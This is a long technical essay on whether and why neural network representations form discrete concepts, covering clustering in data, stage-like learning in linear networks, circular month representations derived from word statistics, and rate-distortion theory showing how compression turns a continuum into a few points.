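# Why Learned Representations Form Discrete Concepts, and How Far the Evidence Goes

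## What "discrete" means for a learned concept

Neural networks compute with numbers that can vary smoothly, yet researchers who look inside trained networks often report something like separate concepts, one for dogs and another for wolves, with little in between. Such concepts are usually called "discrete". This pattern matters to interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, because separate concepts would be much easier to find and list than a smooth continuum. People disagree about how common the pattern is and what causes it, partly because "discrete" covers at least five different claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

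### Points, density and peaks

Suppose we give a few thousand photographs of dogs and wolves to a network that recognises animals. The network processes each photograph in a series of layers. A layer is a row of simple units (neurons), and each neuron combines numbers from the layer before into one new number, its activation. The list of all the activations in a layer is the photograph's representation at that layer. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) treats this list as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer, called activation space. This space usually has many dimensions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) compares language models whose activation spaces have between 896 and 4,096 dimensions.

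Each photograph's representation is a point, and the points are closer together in some places than in others. The density at a place is the share of points that fall in a small region around it, divided by the volume of that region. A peak is a place where the density is higher than anywhere immediately around it. A cluster is a group of points separated from the rest by a region of lower density.

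By contrast, a continuous manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which the represented quantity varies smoothly. If someone films a dog turning its head from left to right, the representation moves a little with each frame and traces a curve along which the head's angle changes. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* that researchers usually have only a finite set of points and interpolate the curve between them. Treating every point on the curve as a meaningful value is an extra assumption. To support it, they argue, researchers need inputs that naturally land between the known points, and later layers must treat such points as intermediate values.

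### Five claims under one word

In the most literal sense, concepts are discrete if their examples form separate peaks in the distribution of activations. Photographs of dogs and wolves would then form two peaks along some direction in activation space that runs from doglike to wolflike, with huskies and other doubtful cases spread thinly between them. Having two kinds of animal does not guarantee two peaks, because two groups form a single peak when their centres are close together relative to their spread.

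A claim about components counts directions instead. A component is one independent direction of variation or correlation. Suppose the dog photographs vary in exactly three such directions, which happen to track coat colour, body size and camera angle, and suppose the variation in each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then a representation z has the form

z = μ + s₁a₁u₁ + s₂a₂u₂ + s₃a₃u₃

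where μ is the average representation, the u's are three perpendicular directions, the s's give the spread along each, and the a's are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. Within these three dimensions the density is highest at μ and falls away whichever way one moves. The cloud has three components and one peak.

Learned concepts are discrete, in the sense used here, if a summary that has to become cruder drops some components outright instead of blurring all of them. For example, a summary of coat colour, size and angle would keep two and drop the third. Being able to count the components is not enough, since any count is a whole number. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* predicts outright dropping in the latent shared by two observers who watch one room through different cameras (a latent is a variable that summarises an input or explains what several observations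 have in common). For Gaussian variables, the author expects the shared concept to lose components one at a time, rather than fade evenly, as the overlap between the views weakens. A component that survives can still take any value on a continuous scale. The author thinks the prediction could be tested on neural networks but does not report such a test.

Other researchers use "discrete" to mean that a feature is either on or off. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and many researchers assume that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space. Bau's example is whether a dog's head appears in a photo. The feature's value is zero for most photos and positive for the few, perhaps 1%, that contain one, and it can be larger when the photo shows many dogs. If the positive values start just above zero and become less common as they increase, the density along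 this direction has a single peak at zero and no dip, so there are no separate clusters even though the feature is off nearly all the time.

If a feature were a stricter kind of switch, its exact positive value would not matter. Some evidence points this way. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that Lindsey found removing a feature from a language model affected its performance much more than doubling the feature did. Turning the feature down also changed the output almost as much as removing it, so any threshold is probably not far below the feature's usual value.

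Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that networks can behave like switches because of the nonlinear functions inside them. One of these is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For inputs near zero, its output is graded, with σ(−1) at about 0.27 and σ(1) at about 0.73. For inputs further from zero, its output is almost binary, with σ(−6) at about 0.002 and σ(6) at about 0.998. The same unit can therefore produce graded or nearly binary outputs, depending on how large its inputs are.

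The sigmoid also gives a small example of steps, where a network's later behaviour changes abruptly as the representation changes smoothly. Let x be a photograph's position on the line from doglike to wolflike, and let x follow a standard normal distribution, which has a single peak at 0. Let the later layers output the probability of "wolf" as σ(20x). This probability climbs from about 5% at x = −0.15 to about 95% at x = 0.15. The network gives a confident answer for nearly nine photographs in ten, even though they form no clusters and the border between the two classes, a plane through activation space, lies where photographs are most common. Clusters can also occur without steps. If the photographs form two tight clusters far apart, and the later layers compute 3x + 1, the output changes at the same rate in the empty gap as inside the clusters.

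Janiak and colleagues looked for steps in real language models. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations after the first layer, at the last position in the text, as A and B. They then reran the first prompt with A replaced by a blend, A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activations moved from those of the unaltered run. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the output hardly changed at first as α increased, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When the prompts differed only by a nearly equivalent word ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust"), the output moved almost in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues infer that activations lie in "stable regions" with sharp borders, and that similar prompts tend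 to share a region.

The curves were nearly straight in models with random weights. They became sharper with more training and were sharper in larger models. The group saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma, Google's family of open models. Because the experimenters made the blends themselves, the results show where behaviour changes, but not how often ordinary text falls near those points.

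The difference between steps and clusters also has practical consequences. Some few-step generators work well on continuous image latents but produce incoherent text when the same approach is applied to continuous text latents. Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, attributes this failure to the sharpness of the decoder that turns a latent into words. A smooth map cannot determine which side of a sharp border its output should fall on before the decoder converts it into words.

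The remaining claim is that the set of possible concepts has gaps. A mind may have the concept "tree" or lack it, but no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to "tree". The claim does not cover where photographs fall in activation space. It comes from the natural abstractions agenda of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose central hypothesis is that many different minds and machines learn similar abstractions.

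*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of the agenda, uses a rotating gear to show what concepts would look like if they were not discrete. One system might track the gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T. Another might track only a mixture, aω + bT. Varying a and b smoothly gives a continuous family of concepts, each keeping slightly different information about the gear. If the hypothesis is right, most systems use velocity and temperature, and hardly any use the mixtures. The paper adds that the separation between concepts need not be perfect. Slightly different concepts can be best for systems with different values or surroundings, as long as one natural concept does not blend into the next.

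The gear also shows that concepts can have gaps between them without clusters in the data. Velocity can take any value, and a record of the gear's speeds might well form one smooth hump. Clusters also do not obviously produce gaps. If a few photographs lie between the dogs and the wolves, we can move the border of "dog" through them by any small amount, and each position defines a slightly different category. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these are all versions of one concept, and that no similar continuum connects "dog" to "dog or wolf". A commenter in the discussion of *Natural Latents* suggests a reason. The members of a cluster determine its parameters, such as its centre, and the parameters determine which points are members. For a given set of data, only a fairly small, discrete set of candidate clusters satisfies both definitions at once, and the commenter thinks this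 is part of what happens with "dog".

A single paper can make several of these claims at once. Miao, Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, to analyse how a 3D reconstruction model encodes 53,000 objects. They report that the model encodes discrete features, that its activations approximate a discrete state space, and that phase-like transitions drive this. "Discrete features" suggests switches, "state space" suggests clusters and "transitions" suggests steps. The model could have all three, but each needs a separate test.

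### Two meanings of "mode"

In statistics a mode is a peak, and a distribution with two peaks is bimodal. In linear algebra a mode is a component. The standard way to find components is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix M, for example one that holds the correlations between inputs and outputs, as a sum:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and s is the strength of the pairing. The Gaussian cloud of dog photographs thus has three algebraic modes but one statistical mode. Two tight clusters on a line have one algebraic mode and two statistical modes.

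Writers on learned concepts use "mode" in different senses, often without saying which they mean. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), modes are components of the input-output correlations. A deep linear network learns the stronger ones sooner, and it can learn each in a rapid, stage-like transition. A reader who took these modes for peaks in a distribution would picture clusters appearing one after another, which is a different theory. The word also means components in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) and in the prediction that shared concepts will drop "modes" one at a time. Gupta and colleagues use "activation modes" to mean clusters. Boleda uses the word in its everyday sense of a way of working, describing networks as switching between discrete and distributed modes.

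The meaning of "latent" has also changed. In statistics, where the term originated, a latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly. In work on image and text generators, as *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) explains, "latent" now means a compact representation, which the network often computes from the input without randomness.

### The question and the rival answers

It is unclear which of the five claims hold for trained networks, and why. One possible explanation is that the data are already clustered, as animals are into species, and the network learns those clusters. Another is that a network that has to compress its input into few bits may do best with a handful of separate points, and the amount of error allowed could determine how many components the compressed version keeps. Noise, or interference between features that share the same neurons, might favour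 codes that are far apart. Discreteness might also come from the training objective, which often requires a choice among labels or words, or from components of the network, such as the sigmoid.

Some researchers doubt that learned concepts are so discrete. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, emphasizes that networks represent numbers and the months of the year in geometric structures that reflect the structure of the world. Goodfire also reports that sparse autoencoders tend to break one smooth manifold into many redundant features. If so, some of the separateness would come from the tool.

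Boleda argues that language models hold both near-discrete and continuous representations, with everything in between, and that this suits language, where grammar is more rule-like than word meaning. Her criterion for "near-discrete" differs from all five claims. It requires that a small part of the network be causally involved in encoding or processing a single piece of linguistic information, in a way that people can interpret. In one of her examples, changing the activation of a single neuron in a translation system turned a French verb from the past tense to the present. This is good evidence that the neuron helps to control tense, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's activations fall into two groups or spread along a continuum.

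## Clusters already present in the data

The simplest explanation for discrete concepts is that the network finds them in its data. Most kinds of animal do not blend into one another, though dogs and wolves come close. No living animal is halfway between a horse and a frog, so no photograph shows one. A network that only kept similar inputs together and different inputs apart would end up with separate clusters for horses and frogs.

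Datasets often widen these gaps. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs. Its makers chose ten distinct classes, including aeroplanes and dogs, and left out most things that might fall between them.

Text is discrete in a more literal way, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, has about 256,000 tokens. The model first looks up a vector for each token, so each token maps to one point, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. At this stage, Gemma's representations can occupy at most about 256,000 points. Later layers mix in information from the preceding text, so the same word gets different vectors in different contexts. A finite vocabulary therefore guarantees separate points only at the first stage.

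Words can also be discrete when the things they describe are not. Hues form a continuous range, which English speakers divide into "red", "orange" and so on. If a network trained on English had separate clusters for red and orange, that separation would have come from the speakers, and we would still have to explain why they divide the range at all.

### Looking for gaps in image data

Most combinations of pixels look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a much thinner surface within the space of all possible images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, asked whether this is one connected surface or several separate ones. In their motivating example, we can probably morph any handwritten 2 into any other 2 while passing only through 2s, but morphing a 2 into an 8 is likely to produce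 shapes along the way that are neither.

Checking directly for empty space in hundreds or thousands of dimensions is hard, so the group used a known weakness of image generators. Many generators draw a random vector from a bell curve and turn it into an image with a continuous function. Such a function can stretch or fold a connected region but cannot split it. If the real images lie on two separate surfaces, a single generator that covers both must also produce some images that lie between them. Using a separate generator for each class avoids this problem.

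The group compared one generator for the whole dataset with one per class, using the same amount of compute. The separate generators have more parameters in total, so as a control the group also trained separate generators on random sets of images. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

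| Dataset | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Dividing the images by class clearly helped on MNIST, FMNIST and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the random groups had the best average, but the errors are too large to rank the three methods. On CIFAR-100, dividing by class did much worse. Brown and colleagues suspect that each class had too few images, and they beat the single generator's score of 134.3 when they divided the images by clustering instead.

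They regard disconnected data as the simplest explanation for the improvements. However, drawing only 2s is easier for a generator even if a few oddly shaped digits connect the 2s to the 8s. The random groups don't rule this out, because each is as varied as the whole dataset. The scores are therefore consistent with thinly populated gaps as well as empty ones, and either kind of gap would be enough for clusters.

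The group also estimated intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying on the surface. The estimates differed between classes in every dataset except SVHN, which suggests several surfaces of different dimension. But they are based on distances between neighbouring images, and Schulte and Rügamer show that estimators of this kind underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. In neural networks, the estimates also often rise from one layer to the next, although the usual kinds of layer cannot increase the true dimension. The differences between classes are therefore weaker evidence than the generator scores.

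All of this concerns pixels, and a network need not preserve the gaps in its input. It can map two separate surfaces to the same place. It can also stretch a sparsely populated region until the representations there are spread very thinly, although a continuous network cannot split connected data into disconnected pieces.

### How a network learns a tree of categories

It is easier to see how structure in the data gets into a network when the network is simple enough to solve exactly. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed such a network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. It receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties. The network is linear, so it only multiplies by weights and adds. The first weights, W₁, turn the input x into a hidden representation h = W₁x, and the second, W₂, turn h into a prediction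 W₂h.

Here is a slightly enlarged version of their example:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each item has its own input unit, this table is the input-output correlation matrix, apart from a constant factor. Its singular value decomposition has four components. The strongest, with singular value s = √7 ≈ 2.65, treats all four items alike and mostly reflects the fact that everything grows. The next, with s = √3 ≈ 1.73, gives the animals and plants opposite signs. The last two, both with s = 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

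When training starts from small random weights, the network learns each component independently of the others. Let a be the strength with which it has learned a component so far, so that a should eventually reach s. Both layers have to carry the component, and each holds a weight of about √a for it. Training changes each layer's weight at a rate proportional to the other layer's weight times the remaining error, s − a. Together, these give

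τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. At first a is close to zero, so almost nothing happens even though the error is large. As each layer's weight grows, it speeds up the other layer, and a rises quickly until the error runs out. To go from a small starting value ε to within ε of s takes a time of about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With ε = 0.001, the network finishes learning the shared component at about 3.0τ, "animal or plant" at 4.3τ, and the two finer distinctions at 6.9τ. Each component takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of full strength, whatever its starting value, but smaller initial weights lengthen the delay before the rise. This makes learning look like a series of stages. A network with a single layer of weights has no such feedback and would finish learning all four components between 6.9τ and 7.9τ.

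An item's position in the hidden layer along a component is √a times the item's entry in that component. Early in training, the four items are therefore very close together. They then separate into a pair of animals and a pair of plants, and later each pair splits.

Saxe and his co-authors show that the same thing happens with larger trees. They generate properties by passing them down an evolutionary tree, where each branch has a small chance of changing them, so items with a recent common ancestor resemble each other most. Broader distinctions then have larger singular values, so "animal or plant" comes before "bird or fish". The four-item table shows why. The squared singular value for "animal or plant" exceeds the one for "canary or salmon" by 2(w − b), where w is the number of properties shared by two animals (2) and b is the number shared by an animal and a plant (1). The broad distinction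 therefore comes first as long as w is larger than b. Saxe and his co-authors also construct similarity patterns in which a middle or bottom level of the tree comes first.

The data can also decide whether the network learns a category at all. Suppose a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, within a noisy dataset of N₁ items and N₂ properties. The authors define its coherence as

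C = SNR × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network does not pick out the category, however long it trains. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has C ≈ 1.26 and succeeds. A category of 30 items and 40 properties has C ≈ 0.95 and fails.

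This theory explains discrete components and abrupt stages in training, but not separate peaks. The example ends with four separate points in the hidden layer because it began with four separate items. If the data included a smooth range of creatures from canary-like to salmon-like, a linear network would spread them smoothly along the same direction. It would also turn a bell-shaped cloud of inputs into another bell-shaped cloud. In the theory, position along a direction measures how typical an item is, so a sparrow can be further along the bird direction than a penguin.

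Some of the stage-like learning seems to carry over to more realistic networks. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learns in stages when its initial weights are small. Each stage has a long plateau, then a rapid change in which the rank of the weights (roughly, the number of components in use) increases by at most one. In full-sized image models, the rank of the difference between the trained and initial weights also grew gradually, though the pattern was harder to see on CIFAR-10 than on the larger ImageNet.

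### Ten classes from five labels

In ordinary image classification, the labels coincide with the natural groups in the data, so it is hard to tell which produced the clusters. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, separated the two by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the five labels until it made no errors on the training images.

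At a coarse scale, the representations formed five clusters, but the two original classes within each cluster remained apart, even after 1,000 passes through the data. If only the labels mattered, aeroplanes and dogs, which shared a label, would have ended up in the same place, as neural collapse (the convergence of last-layer representations that share a label to one point) would suggest.

To measure how much of the original structure survived, the researchers reduced the representations to two dimensions and used a clustering method to find two groups under each merged label. They then trained a linear classifier on the original representations, with these groups as labels, and tested it on new photographs. It identified the ten original classes with 93% accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels. An arbitrary split could not have produced this accuracy, although the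 clustering method would have returned two groups even if there were no gap between them. The researchers also had to supply the number of classes, and they matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the best score.

The order in which the clusters formed also suggests that the data already contained ten groups. The representations formed ten clusters partway through training, and the five larger ones appeared later. When the researchers instead split each class at random to make 20 labels, the network again moved towards ten clusters first.

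The merged classes were very different, though. A network that has to put aeroplanes and dogs under one label probably still needs to recognise each separately. Yang and colleagues tried a more natural case with CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are grouped into 20 broader categories. When they trained on the broad categories, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed but were separate from buses and trains, and crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. The network's finer clusters thus reflected large differences between kinds of object, but not smaller ones that people can easily name.

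The result also depends on the network. The fine structure appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design, and it was stronger under some training settings than others. All these networks were trained on the same photographs, so the gaps in the data cannot fully explain the structure.

### Smooth shapes from word counts

If data with gaps produce clusters, data without gaps should produce smooth representations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) make this argument for words about time and place in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Language models represent the months of the year as a circle and historical years as a curve, and the researchers derive both shapes from how often words appear near each other.

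The derivation uses word embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and assign one fixed vector to each word. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words i and j close together in a text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. Define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is positive if the two words appear together more often than they would by chance. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that training gives the words coordinates that match the strongest eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors play the same role here as singular components do in the canary example.

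The group then assumes that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, so January and March appear together as often as June and August. The group calls this property translation symmetry and checked it on Wikipedia. For months i and j, it means that Mᵢⱼ equals some function C(i − j), where the count wraps around from December to January.

Any matrix of this form has waves as its eigenvectors. If we multiply M by the wave cos(2πj/12), we get

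Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), with λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12)

where d runs over the 12 possible gaps. The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, because C is the same for a gap forwards and a gap backwards and the leftover sine terms cancel. The same holds for sin(2πj/12). Each month therefore has the coordinates cos(2πj/12) and sin(2πj/12), up to a common scale, and these trace a circle. Waves that repeat two or more times a year are also eigenvectors. In the Wikipedia data the link between months weakens roughly exponentially as the gap grows, which gives the faster waves smaller eigenvalues. They add ripples to the circle without hiding it.

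Years do not wrap around, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles, and the result is an open curve. The match to real text is good but imperfect. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the curve has kinks at those years.

The group then removed the direct evidence for the circle by setting the entry in M for every pair of months to zero, the value it would have if months appeared together only by chance. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left May out when choosing which directions to plot, because "may" is also a verb.) Their explanation is that many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The twelve months account for only 144 entries in M, which matter little when much of the vocabulary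 carries the same seasonal pattern.

They tested this by building vectors from a tiny vocabulary, again without the links between months. The 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle. When the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. The circle therefore reflects a continuous latent variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once.

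Although the derivation covers only word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B. The derivation also doesn't show whether ordinary uses of "January" and "February" leave a gap between them. Twelve vectors are separate points even if they lie on a perfect circle, and researchers still disagree about whether the similar ring for the days of the week is continuous. When Karkada and colleagues treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates traced the predicted curve. That is better evidence for a continuum than the 12 months alone, because the dates provide meaningful points between the months.

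### What the data leave unexplained

The smooth circles are consistent with the view that clusters come from the data, and they support a more general version of it, in which the shape of the representation follows the shape of the statistics. The linear network of Saxe and colleagues forms clusters, trees or rings depending on which structure the data have. Karkada and colleagues describe a model of text in which each word has both a time of year and several yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural. The attributes and the season occupy separate directions, so the words can form a circle along some directions and sharp divisions along others. The circles do show that learning doesn't always turn a continuum into clusters.

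This view does not easily explain why networks trained on the same data differ. VGG's lack of fine structure is one example. Janiak and colleagues also found that a language model's output changes more sharply between two prompts as training continues and in larger models, though neither more training nor a larger model adds gaps to the text. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory does not yet explain the geometry others have found for hierarchical categories, the standard example of natural kinds.

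The number of distinctions a network keeps depends on its capacity as well as on the data. In the canary example, the data determine how strong each component is, but a linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns even the weakest. A network with only two hidden units learns just the two strongest, so it never separates the canary from the salmon.

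## When compression turns a continuum into points

Limited capacity can also turn data that have no gaps into a few separate points. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the data, which errors matter, and how the system is penalized for the information it uses.

### The price of information

Suppose a sender sees a number x and passes on a summary, from which a receiver makes an estimate y, the reproduction. The distortion is the average error, for example the average of (x − y)². The rate is the information that y keeps about x:

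I(X;Y) = E[ln(p(y|x) / q(y))]

Here p(y|x) is the probability that x is mapped to y, q(y) is how often y occurs overall, and E is an average over x and y. The natural logarithm gives the rate in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If the estimate does not depend on x, the rate is zero.

Shannon (1959) studied the rate-distortion function R(D), the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D. Martínez illustrates it with a fair coin in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*. Reporting every toss correctly takes 1 bit per toss, while always guessing "heads" takes no bits and is wrong half the time. With half a bit per toss, the best scheme is wrong about 11% of the time.

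There are two ways to choose a point on this curve. One is to fix an error budget D and minimise the rate. The other is to fix a price and minimise the total cost

rate + β × distortion

where β is the number of nats worth spending to reduce the distortion by one unit. When β is small, information is expensive relative to accuracy, so the pressure to compress is strong.

Setting a distortion budget and setting a weight β on distortion trace the same curve, R(D), which falls more and more slowly as D grows. For a given β, reducing distortion is worthwhile until the next unit of reduction would add more than β nats to the rate, which happens where the slope of the curve is −β. Each budget therefore corresponds to a value of β, though a single value fits every budget along a straight part of the curve. So "the error budget made the code discrete" and "compression pressure made the code discrete"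 are the same explanation, as long as "error" means distortion.

### How an even spread breaks into two points

Let x be equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Its variance σ² is 1/3, and its distribution has no gaps or peaks. The problem is to find the set of estimates that minimizes squared error.

Suppose we have chosen how often to use each estimate, q(y). The cheapest way to assign each x to an estimate is then

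p(y|x) = q(y) e^(−β(x−y)²) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ q(y) e^(−β(x−y)²)

so nearby estimates are more likely, but the choice is random. The total cost comes to −E[ln Z(x)]. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *On Convergence of Discrete Schemes for Computing the Rate-Distortion Function*, start from this form, which leaves only q to choose.

A test shows whether a given q is the best one. *On Grünbaum's problem for symmetric configurations* (2026) credits it to Fix and states it for sources with finitely many values. For a continuous source, it uses the function

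c(y) = E[e^(−β(x−y)²) / Z(x)]

If c(y) > 1 for some y, moving a little weight to that y lowers the objective. The best q therefore has c(y) ≤ 1 everywhere, with c(y) = 1 at each estimate y with positive weight.

Now suppose the receiver always answers 0, the mean. Then Z(x) = e^(−βx²), and

c(y) = e^(−βy²) E[e^(2βxy)] ≈ 1 − βy²(1 − 2βσ²) for small y

This stays below 1 as long as β is less than 1/(2σ²), which is 1.5 here. The same limit on β is enough for larger values of y. For the even spread, the average E[e^(2βxy)] equals sinh(2βy)/(2βy), and sinh(t)/t never exceeds e^(t²/6), so c(y) is at most 1 for every y when β is at most 1.5. In that range, the best summary contains no information.

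Above 1.5, the single point splits into two, at −a and a. A value x goes to a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4βax)) and otherwise to −a. Each point has to lie at the average of the values assigned to it, which gives

a = E[x tanh(2βax)]

At β = 3, the solution is a ≈ 0.44. The two points are completely separate, but the assignment is soft, so x = 0.1 goes to the positive point 63% of the time and to the negative one 37%. At about β = 4.4, a third point appears at the centre, with almost no weight at first.

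Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, turned this behaviour into a clustering method. The method starts at a high "temperature" (a small β), where all the data belong to one cluster. As the temperature falls, clusters split at a series of critical values, which Rose compares to phase transitions in physics. If the user limits the number of clusters, each data point belongs entirely to one cluster at zero temperature. Rose shows that the procedure is equivalent to computing the rate-distortion function. An earlier thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, calculates the critical β exactly for the first split and approximately for later ones.

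### Why a bell curve stays smooth

A Gaussian source becomes unstable at the same price but does not break into points. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ², E[e^(2βxy)] = e^(2β²σ²y²), so the test function for a single point at the mean is

c(y) = exp(−βy²(1 − 2βσ²))

At β = 1/(2σ²), this equals 1 for every y, whereas for the even spread it equals 1 only at the centre. No pair of points has an advantage, and the best reproduction spreads out into a narrower bell curve. Mao, Gray and Linder (2010) note in *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources* that its variance is σ² − D. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the corresponding rate, ½ ln(σ²/D), and its slope shows that β corresponds to an allowed distortion of D = 1/(2β).

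The table compares two sources that both have a variance of 1/3. Rates are in nats.

| β | Even spread: best estimates | Rate | Distortion | Bell curve: best estimates | Rate | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | ±0.34 | 0.20 | 0.21 | bell curve, standard deviation 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 3 | ±0.44 | 0.39 | 0.14 | bell curve, standard deviation 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
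| 4 | ±0.47 | 0.48 | 0.11 | bell curve, standard deviation 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

In one dimension, the best reproduction is usually a set of discrete points, and the Gaussian is an exception. Mao and his co-authors summarise two theorems about squared error. Rose proved in 1994 that the best reproduction of a continuous one-dimensional source is continuous only if the Shannon lower bound holds with equality, and is otherwise discrete. Fix had already shown that finitely many points are enough if the source stays within a bounded range, as the evenly spread source does.

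The Shannon lower bound is

R(D) ≥ h(X) − ½ ln(2πeD)

where h(X) is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the source is. Equality requires the source to look like the reproduction plus independent Gaussian noise of variance D. A bell curve meets this condition, because it is the sum of two smaller bell curves. The even spread cannot meet it, because Gaussian noise would sometimes carry x past 1.

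The test function shows why there is so little between a continuum and isolated points. For any source, c(y) is a weighted average of bell curves, which makes it so smooth that its values on a short interval determine its values everywhere. If c(y) equals 1 on any interval, it therefore equals 1 on the whole line, and this happens only in the case of equality. For a source that stays between −1 and 1, c(y) falls towards zero far from that range, so it can equal 1 only at isolated points, and only finitely many of them fit in the range.

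However, we can't tell from the theorems how much worse a continuous reproduction would be, and the difference can be small. At β = 3, rate plus β times distortion for the even spread is 1.00 if the receiver always answers 0, and 0.80 with the two best points. A smooth scheme, y = x/2 plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/12, has a distortion of 1/6 and a rate of at most 0.35 nats, so its sum is at most 0.85. It achieves at least three quarters of the possible reduction without using discrete points.

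The advantage of points disappears as the error budget D shrinks to zero. *The Shannon Lower Bound is Asymptotically Tight* (2015) proves that R(D) approaches the lower bound in this limit for all sources that have finite differential entropy and meet a mild condition on how much information remains after rounding. Adding Gaussian noise of variance D to x then takes almost no more bits than the best possible code. The theory thus predicts clearly separate points mainly under strong compression.

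Finding the points can also be difficult. Chen and colleagues note that optimising their locations is a non-convex problem, so a search can get stuck in a poor solution. Mao and his co-authors used Rose's method successfully but point out that nobody has proved it always reaches the best answer. A network that learns by small adjustments could face the same difficulty.

### Prototypes from clumped data

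Martínez applies the theory to human concepts. Some philosophers think of a concept as an unstructured symbol, or "atom". Many psychologists think of it as a prototype (a summary of the typical member) or a set of exemplars (remembered individual cases). Martínez argues that these views are compatible, because efficient compression can produce all three.

In his main example, objects have two numerical features, such as length and weight, and fall into four round Gaussian clumps of equal size, with variance 1 in both directions. He computed the rate-distortion curve for 4,000 samples. The average squared error fell from about 30.6 with no information to about 1.93 at 2 bits, where the best code used just four signals. The sender picks the signal for the nearest clump and the receiver decodes it as that clump's centre, so the signals behave like atoms and the centres are prototypes.

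More signals at the same rate would not have helped. Even forty signals, used a little randomly so that they still carry only 2 bits, could not beat four. But once the rate goes beyond this point, no discrete set of signals is optimal.

The Shannon lower bound explains this abrupt change. The data are four centres plus Gaussian noise, the case where the bound holds with equality. If the error budget equals the noise variance, the best reproduction is the four centres. If the budget is smaller, the reproduction must include some of the noise, so each centre spreads into a small Gaussian cloud. The code is then continuous but still has four separate peaks.

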